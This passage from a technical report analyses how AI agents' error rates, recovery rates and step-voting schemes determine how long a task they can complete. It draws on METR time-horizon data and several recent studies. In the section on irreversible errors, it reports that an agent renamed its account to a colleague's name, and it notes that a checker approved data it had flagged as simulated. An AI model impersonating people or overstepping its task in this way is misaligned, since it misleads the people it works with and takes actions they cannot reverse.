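The evidence that an agent's error rate rises during a task is mixed, but whether it rises greatly affects how much a small gain in per-step reliability helps. Suppose a model gets its first step wrong 1% of the time and its error rate then rises by 0.02 percentage points with every step, reaching 2% after 50 steps. The table compares this model with others that have a lower starting error rate, a slower rise or no rise.

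| Error rate on the first step | Rise per step | 50% step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 69 |
| 1% | 0.02 points | 47 |
| 0.5% | none | 138 |
| 0.5% | 0.02 points | 62 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 points | 78 |

Halving a constant error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate rises during the task and a new model halves only the starting rate, the horizon grows 1.3 times, from 47 steps to 62. Halving both the starting rate and the rise gives 78 steps, about 1.7 times the original. Even a model that never failed on its first step would have a horizon of only 83 steps if its error rate still rose by 0.02 percentage points with each step.

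More generally, suppose the chance of getting through n steps is e^(−c·n^γ), where c sets the overall level of errors and γ sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The 50% horizon is then (0.69/c)^(1/γ), so halving c multiplies it by 2^(1/γ). If the hazard rate is constant, γ is 1 and the horizon doubles. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, γ is 2 and the horizon grows by a factor of only 1.4. If the hazard rate falls, γ is below 1 and the horizon more than doubles. At γ = 0.5, it quadruples.

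A test of single steps can't distinguish these cases. The first two models in the table would both score 99% on it, though one lasts 69 steps and the other 47. Keeping the second model's error rate from rising would make it last almost 50% longer without changing its score. Short tasks can mislead in the same way. In *Beyond pass@1*, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B completed 75.8% and 74.7% of the short tasks, a difference well within the margin of error, but 34.3% and 54.5% of the very long ones.

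## Do success rates on real tasks fall with length as compounding predicts?

In the controlled tests, researchers could grade every step, but on realistic work they usually know only how long a task takes a person and whether the agent finished it. METR has published that information for tens of thousands of runs on software tasks. Since May 2025, several analysts have used it to examine whether success falls with length as p^n predicts. They disagreed first about the shape of the decline, and then about whether one can infer from it what goes wrong during a task.

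### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. This length, the agent's half-life, is also its 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

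This is the horizon formula with human minutes in place of steps, so nobody has to decide what counts as a step. Under the model, a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute ones. Ord also used the model to explain how an agent could complete an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, which seems like just two eight-hour tasks. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour task, it has only a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

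A constant hazard rate also means that the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. (Ord's list also gives a seventieth for 99.9%, which must be a misprint for 1/700.) An agent with a half-life of one hour could complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents will reach a given length at 99% success about four years after they reach it at 50%.

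Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one. He did not test the fit formally and called for someone to do so. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord attributed the difference to noise, but Kwa and colleagues measured a fourfold to sixfold gap between the two horizons across models, which is also wider than the 3.1-fold gap that a constant hazard predicts.

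The model fitted the human professionals worse. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human figures mix stronger and weaker people, which makes the combined success rate fall more slowly than an exponential even if each person's hazard is constant. He warned in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents, which anticipated most of the later argument.

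### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant-hazard model against the more flexible Weibull curve, which is the changing-hazard formula for steps, e^(−c·n^γ), with human time in place of the number of steps n. When the exponent γ, called the shape, is 1, the formula gives Ord's curve. The hazard falls over time if the shape is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

Every model Hamilton tested had a shape below 1. Leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human professionals were at about 0.37. Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models have a higher background rate of failure throughout. Newer models had a much lower hazard overall, but their shapes had not moved towards the human value. He warns that the estimates rest on limited data, and that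 length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's tasks.

METR's own horizons imply similar shape parameters. On a Weibull curve, the shape parameter is 0.82 if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and 0.63 if it is a sixth.

Less than two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because every model's shape was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low, human-like shape would have explained this, but its estimated shape was much like those of the other models.

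### What happens at 99%?

For a given 50% horizon, a lower shape means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. The logistic row uses a slope that makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, about the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance on an eight-hour task |
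|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic | 30 minutes | 1 minute 13 seconds | 20% |

The Weibull and logistic curves agree on the eight-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord puts the factor at about 20 with Hamilton's actual fits. He considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible a priori, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The data can't settle which curve is better. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic curve seven others, by a standard measure of fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how well various curves predicted tasks left out of the fitting, and the Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well.

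METR publishes no 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the answer. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates could take more than 10,000 tasks, while METR has 228.

Even the 80% horizon is less certain than it looks, because METR reads it off the fitted logistic curve. That curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there force it to flatten. METR tried counting every run by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes. The ratio between the two horizons fell from roughly ten to about four. A shape estimated from that ratio therefore depends heavily on how often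 agents fail at very easy tasks.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The hazard, or the chance of failing in the next hour, can fall with length across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks at each length are easy and half are hard, and an agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 30% of the time. Its average success rate is 60% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks, 38% on three-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks.

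Hardly any of the long tasks the agent completes are hard ones, so as tasks get longer, its success rate increasingly reflects the easy ones. If we assumed that all tasks had the same hazard, the agent would seem to get more reliable as it works, with a 60% chance of surviving the first hour and, if it gets that far, 75% for the second, 84% for the third and 88% for the fourth.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. The proof assumes that each task multiplies the hazard by its own difficulty factor, and that the spread of these factors is the same at every task length. Under those assumptions, a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 across tasks can come from any shape of 0.6 or more within them, so the hazard within a task could fall, stay constant or rise. In one simulation, Zhao kept the hazard constant within each task, varied the difficulty across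 tasks, and got a fitted shape of 0.53. Hamilton's fits therefore rule out only hazards that fall more steeply within a task than the fitted curve implies.

A mixture of constant hazards can also produce METR's logistic curves if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the two horizons are closer together, the curve is too steep for such a mixture, and the hazard must rise within at least some tasks. The estimated curves are that steep for o3 and GPT-5 in METR's first data release, but for only one of the ten frontier models in the larger second release.

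METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty even at the same length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a separate difficulty for each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty but under one minute for a task picked at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

People who work on METR's estimates disputed the second figure. One of them had built a similar statistical model that gave 80% horizons about twice METR's, and suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because it included tasks whose human times are only estimates. They agreed that a random task is the right one to ask about. METR's published 80% figure for the same AI model was 15 minutes, so the choice of method can change the figure more than tenfold.

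Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. By METR's analysis, about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If a task's recorded length is too short, agents will fail at it more often than that length would predict, which lowers the measured success rate on short tasks. METR expects this to make 80% horizons look too short, perhaps by about 20%, though it can't rule out anything from no effect to 50%. Part of the apparent fall in hazard would then come from errors in the recorded lengths.

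Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates stay nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, which doesn't match simple compounding either. If an agent succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks, a constant hazard predicts 21% on thirty-minute ones, but their finding implies that its success rate would barely change. Human minutes are a poor measure of an agent's steps in this range, whatever its hazard does within a task.

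### What repeated runs can add

The analyses that fit a curve to average success rates make little use of METR's repeated runs of each task. Zhao shows how to use them to distinguish a changing hazard from a mix of easy and hard tasks.

In the example of easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds twice in a row on the same one-hour task 81% of the time if the task is easy and 9% of the time if it is hard. The average is 45%, the same as its success rate on a single run of a two-hour task. The two rates match for any mixture of difficulties because, when the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run at the same difficulty.

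If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a long run is riskier than the first. Completing two one-hour runs is then more likely than completing one two-hour run, and as likely as completing a single run of, say, an hour and a quarter. If the hazard falls, the equivalent single run is longer than two hours. For a Weibull hazard with shape γ within tasks, the equivalent run is 2^(1/γ) times as long as each of the two. Comparing the success curves for one run and for two therefore shows whether the hazard rises or falls. Zhao proves that the comparison shows this even if the hazard doesn't have the Weibull form.

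Zhao applied this to both of METR's public data releases and found no model whose hazard reliably fell. The results suggested a rising hazard for most of the strongest models. In the first release, all five models with a 50% horizon above about 100 minutes had 95% intervals that indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao paired only runs that METR had launched in different batches. For GPT-5, requiring two successes lowered the success rate about as much as making the task 1.2 times longer (interval 1.1 to 1.4), whereas the factor would be 2 under a constant hazard. A preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also suggests a rising hazard. It found that requiring four successes shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 on average across models, compared with 4 under a constant hazard.

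The second release gave weaker results. Only five strong models had enough runs from different batches, and three of those had intervals on the rising side. When Zhao excluded tasks with estimated times and kept only those that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strong models had intervals on the rising side. The result seems to depend on how METR obtained its task lengths, and Zhao could not identify why.

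The result also depends on two conditions that can't be confirmed from METR's data. The runs of a task must be independent of each other, and the spread of difficulty must be the same for short tasks as for long ones. If runs share a cause of failure, such as faulty test equipment, their outcomes will agree more often than those of independent runs, and the method will find a rising hazard that isn't there. Comparing runs from different batches removes causes confined to one batch, but not those that persist across batches. Interpreting the result as a hazard that rises during a task also requires assuming that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task carried on for another hour. Otherwise, a shape parameter above 1 might mean only that difficulty for an AI rises faster than human working time.

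### Slips or missing skills?

Every curve so far has modeled failures as random, occurring at some rate. An agent might instead fail because it lacks a skill the task requires. If software tasks draw their subtasks from a large pool, and the agent can't do some of those subtasks at all, then a longer task is more likely to include one it can't do. If the agent can't do 2% of the pool, it completes a task of n subtasks with probability 0.98^n, and its 50% horizon is 34 subtasks.

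That is the same formula as for random slips, and averaged over many tasks the two explanations give the same curve. They differ when the agent tries the same task again. On a task of 34 subtasks, an agent that fails only through slips will almost always have mixed results over six attempts, while one that fails only for lack of a skill will get the same result all six times.

METR's repeated runs of the same model on the same task agree far more often than they would if slips were independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human, with each run independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. The 60% already accounts for very short tasks that nearly every model passes and very long ones that nearly every model fails. They conclude that repeated runs carry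 partly redundant information, and give them less weight in their estimates.

Unanimity alone doesn't prove that a skill is missing. An agent with a 98% chance on a task will pass it six times out of six 89% of the time, and six failures in a row could come from a long series of risky steps or a fault in the task. The 83% does rule out a single hazard rate per human minute that applies to every task. In the remaining 17% of sets, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same task, so missing skills can't explain every failure. The GPT-5 results also look like a blend of missing skills and errors at individual steps, since a third of the tasks near its horizon had mixed results.

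Different models also tend to succeed on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results across tasks. Some of that is because every model does better on short tasks. But they also find that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite with more easy tasks would lengthen every model's horizon at once. If failures were mainly random slips at a rate set by human time, tasks that take humans the same time would be about equally hard for a given model.

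Missing skills also complicate Zhao's result. If longer tasks are more likely to need a skill the agent lacks, the spread of difficulty changes with length, which violates the method's central condition. If missing skills were the only cause of failure, two runs of the same task would always agree, so requiring a second success wouldn't lower the success rate. The calculation would then return an extremely steep rise in hazard even though no agent had become less reliable as it worked. The findings for the strongest models could therefore reflect tasks they can't do. To separate the explanations, Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly at each of several lengths, for example by stopping it at successive points.

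### How much a small gain buys

Raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% cuts the hazard rate by a factor of 5.1. The horizon then grows 5.1 times if the hazard is constant within a task, about 15 times if it falls during the task (Weibull shape 0.6), and only 2.3 times if it rises (shape 2).

Hamilton's fits support the 15-fold figure only if the hazard falls within each task. The shape of 0.6 could instead come from mixing easy and hard tasks that each have a constant hazard. In that case, dividing every task's hazard by 5.1 has the same effect as making every task 5.1 times shorter, so the horizon grows exactly 5.1 times. The gain depends on the shape within tasks, which can't be determined from the curves. Zhao's estimates for the strongest models in the second release have a median shape of about 1.9, which would make the horizon about 2.3 times as long.

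The top of this range has the least evidence. Hazards stayed level or rose in the controlled experiments, and the repeated runs show no sign of a fall. A factor between about two and five seems more likely for a gain that applies equally to every task.

That last condition matters when the agent fails because it lacks skills. Raising the share of subtasks in the pool that the agent can do from 95% to 99% also makes its horizon 5.1 times as long, but the agent has to learn four-fifths of the subtasks it couldn't do before. Being more careful on subtasks it can already do would not lengthen the horizon.

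Slips can produce a similar problem if a gain applies to only some tasks. The agent with the easy and hard tasks has a 50% horizon of about 1.6 hours. Cutting its hazard 5.1-fold on both kinds raises that to 8 hours. The same cut raises the horizon to only 2.5 hours if it applies just to the easy tasks, where the agent already had a 90% chance of success per hour, and to 4.3 hours if it applies just to the hard ones.

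## What changes when an agent can catch its own mistakes?

In the horizon formula, every mistake is final, but an agent that mistypes a file name can read the error message and try again. Correcting a mistake adds a few steps, while leaving it uncorrected may make the whole task fail.

### The unrecovered error rate

The recovery rate, r, is the share of an agent's errors that it later puts right without outside help. If the agent gets a share 1 − p of its steps wrong and leaves a share 1 − r of those errors in place, its unrecovered error rate is

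(1 − p)(1 − r)

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and recovers from 80% of its errors has an unrecovered error rate of 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, the same as an agent that gets 99% of its steps right and never recovers from an error. If the unrecovered error rate replaces the per-step error rate in the horizon formula, both agents have a 50% horizon of 69 steps, though their scores on a test of single steps would differ by four percentage points.

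| Recovery rate | 50% step horizon at 95% per step | 50% step horizon at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.5 | 69 |
| 50% | 27 | 138 |
| 80% | 69 | 346 |
| 90% | 138 | 693 |
| 95% | 277 | 1,386 |

At any fixed recovery rate, raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% makes the horizon about five times as long. Raising the recovery rate from 80% to 90% doubles the horizon, even if per-step reliability stays the same. A new model with both improvements can complete tasks ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show only the four-point gain in reliability.

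The formula leaves out the extra steps that recovery takes. If an agent errs on 5% of its steps and needs three extra steps to repair each error, a 100-step task grows by about 15 steps, and some of those may go wrong too. Mistakes that stay in the history can also make new ones more likely, as the experiments on self-conditioning found. The formula also uses one recovery rate for all errors, although some are much easier to repair than others.

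METR's time horizons already include the effect of recovery, because they depend only on whether the agent finished the task. A model's horizon can grow because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it fixes more of them, and the horizon alone doesn't show which.

### How often do agents recover?

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 1,259 records of agents doing web and desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets or searching for flights. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every mark. For each error, they specified what evidence in the record would show that the agent had corrected it. In one run, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field. It noticed one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

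The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. In 172 cases the agent recovered without any sign that it had noticed the error. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may pick the right product in the end.

On the desktop tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from 60.9%. By Duan's counts, the newer Claude model averaged about half as many errors per run as the older one (1.0, down from 1.9) and about a third as many unrecovered errors (0.35, down from 1.05). The comparison is rough because it doesn't adjust for the number of steps in each run and because the researchers dropped more of the older model's runs for incomplete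 or inconsistent annotation.

Duan's group also found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those where they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some. Recovering from only some errors apparently didn't help, which supports counting only the errors that remain. But about a fifth of the runs with unrecovered errors still succeeded. The tasks where agents recovered from every error may also have been easier, so recovery probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

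A second measurement gives a much lower recovery rate. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had Qwen3-8B carry out long tasks by calling software functions, some of them in simulated customer-service conversations. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged that 19.5% of steps contained errors and that the agent recovered from 18.7% of those errors. With those figures, the formula gives a 50% horizon of 4.0 steps, compared with 3.2 if the agent never recovered.

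The models probably account for much of the difference, since Qwen3-8B is far smaller and weaker than the three that Duan's group tested on desktop tasks. The tasks differ too. On a desktop, the next screenshot often shows that a click missed, while a function call with a wrong but valid value may return a normal-looking result.

The two studies also count errors differently. Duan's group treats repeated failed attempts as one error, while Li and Cai count each erroneous step. If an agent fixes one mistake and then repeats another five times without fixing it, it has recovered from one error in two by the first method and one in six by the second. The recovery rate therefore depends on how errors are defined, and another analyst would need to check the definition before putting either figure into the formula.

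Developers can train agents directly to recover from mistakes. Li and Cai had a stronger model review runs that had gone wrong and write hints, let the agent resume partway through, and then trained it on the results. The agent's average scores rose on both benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise r without making the agent's first attempt at each step much better.

### Errors that surface late

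Agents recover from errors most easily when something tells them they have made one. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually got past explicit error messages, but they lost track of details when no message prompted them. Even successful recovery could be slow. One model was rejected 468 times for choosing an invalid building site before it succeeded with seven placement commands. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, similarly reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside evidence.

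A mistake may not become visible until many steps after it is made. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measures the number of steps between the cause of an error and its first visible sign. In tasks that span several computer programs, this delay can exceed 20 steps. An agent that takes over the work during the delay cannot yet see the error.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the error that led to the failure occurred 18% of the way through and took another 67% of the run to surface. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of them. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one case, a checker noted that the distances given for some gyms were "simulated" but still confirmed the gyms.

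Agents retried or made a new plan in 34 runs but never fully removed the error, typically because the new plan kept the belief that had caused it. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

These figures can't give a recovery rate, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent caught its error and finished the task. A language model also did all the annotation, though in 59% of the 88 runs with a human label, it placed the start of the error within one step of that label.

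Recovery is more limited when an action affects something outside the agent's control. The study's sample contains no such damage, but the researchers describe a run from another test in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back. The researchers also cite work showing that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

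Irreversible errors limit the recovery rate, r. If an agent can't undo 5% of its errors, r can't exceed 95%, and recovery can make its horizon at most about 20 times as long. Any further gain has to come from making fewer errors.

Recovery may also get worse as the work grows. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models on workloads of increasing size. When the models failed a check on one part of the work, they fixed that part within three further checks 84.4% of the time at the smallest size (64K) but only 69.6% at the largest (1M). Allowing seven further checks raised the rate at the largest size only to 73.0%. The share of failures not fixed within three checks roughly doubled, from 15.6% to 30.4%, so an agent with a constant per-step error rate would still leave about twice as many errors uncorrected per step on the largest workloads.

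### Voting on every step

An agent that corrects its mistakes after acting has to notice them first. MAKER, the system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead tries to catch errors before it takes the next step. The researchers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

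For each move, MAKER does the following:

1. It sends the model the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and nothing else. The model has to return the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards an answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts every remaining answer as a vote. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.
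4. It accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other, and uses the resulting position in the prompt for the next move.

MAKER used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers. With k set to 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Sending a fresh prompt for each move stops old mistakes and a growing history from affecting the next answer. In tests of single moves, the model's error rate stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. They discarded long answers as a sign of confusion. About 1 in 1,000 answers of up to roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 longer answers.

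### Why voting multiplies a small gain

To calculate how often a vote goes wrong, the researchers assume that the right answer competes with a single wrong one. Each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The formula follows from a symmetry between right and wrong votes. In any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, it finishes exactly k votes ahead. If the right and wrong votes are swapped, the wrong answer wins by k instead. Each sequence that the right answer wins is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its swapped version, so voting raises the odds of being right to the power k.

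An agent that gets 95% of its steps right has odds of 19 to 1 of being correct on each call. With k = 3, the odds become 19³, or 6,859 to 1. An agent at 99% has odds of 99 to 1, which become 970,299 to 1. The table gives the resulting horizons.

| Lead needed to win (k) | 50% step horizon at 95% per call | 50% step horizon at 99% per call | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 13.5 | 69 | 5 times |
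| 2 | about 250 | about 6,800 | 27 times |
| 3 | about 4,750 | about 670,000 | 140 times |
| 4 | about 90,000 | about 67 million | 740 times |

With voting at k = 3, raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% makes the horizon about 140 times as long, compared with five times as long without voting. Voting catches 99.7% of errors at 95% accuracy and 99.99% at 99% accuracy. The better model makes fewer errors and voting catches a larger share of them, so r, the share of errors caught, rises with p.

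The factor of 140 assumes that k stays the same, but a developer could also compensate for a weaker model by requiring a larger lead. To have at least a 90% chance of completing the million-step puzzle, a model at 95% needs k = 6 and one at 99% needs k = 4. The researchers' formula of roughly k / (2p − 1) calls per step gives 6.7 calls for the weaker model and 4.1 for the better one, so the gain in p saves about 40% of the calls. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per step. The gain in p therefore looks much larger when the number of votes is held fixed than when the length of the task is.

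### What voting needs

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt contains the strategy, so the model only has to carry it out. The researchers know in advance how many steps there are, and each step has one right answer, so software can check the model's answer character by character. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle without a language model, but they wanted to see whether a system could carry out a very long chain of model calls without an error.

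Most work lacks these features. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, and exact matching would not count their correct answers as a match. The researchers suggest using a model to decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model can make mistakes too. They also report promising early results with a version that splits multiplication problems into smaller ones by itself and votes on how to split them, but that is much easier than working out what a customer meant.

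Voting also fails if the model tends to make the same mistake each time. If a model gives the same wrong answer to some step 60% of the time, that answer wins a vote with k = 3 about 77% of the time. Voting therefore makes this step less reliable, and more so as k grows. If the model gives the wrong answer exactly 50% of the time, voting makes no difference. So in the earlier example of 19 routine edits and one step that succeeds half the time, voting on every step would raise the chance of finishing only from 41% to 50%.

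MAKER's errors were close to independent. When the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, with long and badly formatted answers included, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. Discarding those answers removed some of these shared errors, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

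Voting has one advantage over later repair on tasks with outside effects. MAKER compares proposed moves before accepting any, so a similar system could reject a wrong payment before making it. The system would have to obtain several proposals without carrying any out, and the model would have to propose the right payment more often than not.

### Could growing recovery make horizons rise faster than exponentially?

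Kwa and colleagues argue in an appendix that an agent's horizon can't keep doubling at regular intervals if developers ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do every task human experts can with some minimum success rate. Such tasks can be arbitrarily long, so an AGI's horizon at that success rate would be infinite. Steady doubling always gives a finite horizon, so growth would have to speed up at some point. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how sharply growth would speed up.

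The post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that this reasoning comes close to assuming its conclusion. If an infinite horizon requires faster growth, AI may just not be on course to reach one. The post takes more seriously the idea that going from one-week to ten-week tasks needs less new skill than going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks, but doubts that this applies to AI, because models that can pass a work trial often can't do the job.

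Suppose an agent goes off track on 5% of its steps and, once off track, has a 50% chance of recovering at each later step. It will soon be on track about 91% of the time, however long the task. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore infinite, even though it keeps making errors. Similarly, the discussion *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* argues that longer tasks can be easier than short ones because they leave room for correction. For example, a chess grandmaster may lose a very fast game that they would have won with more time.

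The result depends on every error being repairable. If one error in a hundred is unrepairable, the agent's 50% horizon drops from infinity to about 1,300 steps. The post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* also argues that a horizon can't be infinite if there is any chance of an unrecoverable error. The horizon could still grow faster than exponentially before it approached a finite limit.

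Whether error recovery makes horizons grow faster than exponentially depends on how the recovery rate r rises. If each new model leaves half as many errors uncorrected as the last, horizons double with each model, which is exponential growth. If instead r rises by ten points with each model, from 50% to 90%, while p stays at 99%, the horizon goes from 138 steps to 173, 231, 346 and 693. Each gain is proportionally larger than the one before, and the next model, with r at 100%, would have no limit. The rise from 45.6% to 65.9% between the two Claude models is a single comparison, so it fits either pattern.

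There are also reasons to doubt that r will keep rising on long tasks. According to *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, scaling up models makes them more accurate at each step but doesn't seem to change how they accumulate errors over a long task. The Claude comparison suggests that newer models recover more often, but this advantage may shrink as tasks get longer, because recovery dropped on larger workloads.

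METR's measurements don't settle whether growth is exponential or faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the two statistically and gives exponential growth a weight of 0.55 and hyperbolic growth, which is faster, a weight of 0.45 for METR's 50% horizon. Hyperbolic growth gets 0.99 and exponential growth 0.01 when the measure is the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. According to the post, these weights change a lot with which models are included. The data also stop at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from late 2025, and METR's data on human success are weak for long tasks.

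## Can a benchmark score show a gain of this kind?

Developers usually introduce a new model with percentages on fixed sets of tasks, not with a per-step success rate or a recovery rate. A percentage is easy to convert into a change in horizon if every task on the benchmark is a chain of n equally hard steps. The score is then S = p^n, so ln(S) equals n · ln(p). Because the horizon is inversely proportional to ln(p), a rise in the score from S1 to S2 multiplies it by

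ln(S1) / ln(S2)

Estimating how much the horizon grew between two scores on the same benchmark doesn't require knowing the number of steps, because it cancels out. A rise in the score from 90% to 95% means the horizon has roughly doubled, while a rise from 50% to 55% means it has grown by only 16%.

In its study of time horizons across domains, METR converted overall scores to horizons differently. It assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own suite (a slope β of 0.6), then looked for the horizon that would produce the published score. If a benchmark's tasks are all about the same length, this method doubles the horizon each time the odds of success (passes divided by fails) grow by a factor of about 1.8.

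| Rise in score | Growth in horizon, chain of equal steps | Growth in horizon, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 23% to 46% | 1.9 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% to 55% | 1.16 times | 1.26 times |
| 90% to 95% | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 95% to 99% | 5.1 times | 6.7 times |

The two methods roughly agree on high scores but disagree on low ones, including the real data in the second row. That row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under the chain formula, the horizon became 1.9 times as long in both cases, a doubling about every seven and a half months. Under METR's curve, it became 3.4 and 4.4 times as long, a doubling every three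 to four months.

The chain formula probably gives too small a gain here. If all tasks carried the same risk per hour, an agent that completes 46% of the shorter tasks should complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents completed 35%. A mix of easy and hard tasks would explain the difference, and such a mix makes the formula understate any gain that cuts the hazard in the same proportion on every task. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the agent completes 45% of two-hour tasks. Halving its hazard on both kinds doubles its horizon and raises its score to 60%, but the formula gives growth of only 1.6 times.

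On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, success falls much more steeply with task length than METR assumed, so METR's method greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini from its high score.

OpenAI's percentages also depend on what its staff ask agents to do. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. If researchers had given agents more monitoring tasks, the average would have risen even without better models. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved.

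### Smooth progress that looks sudden

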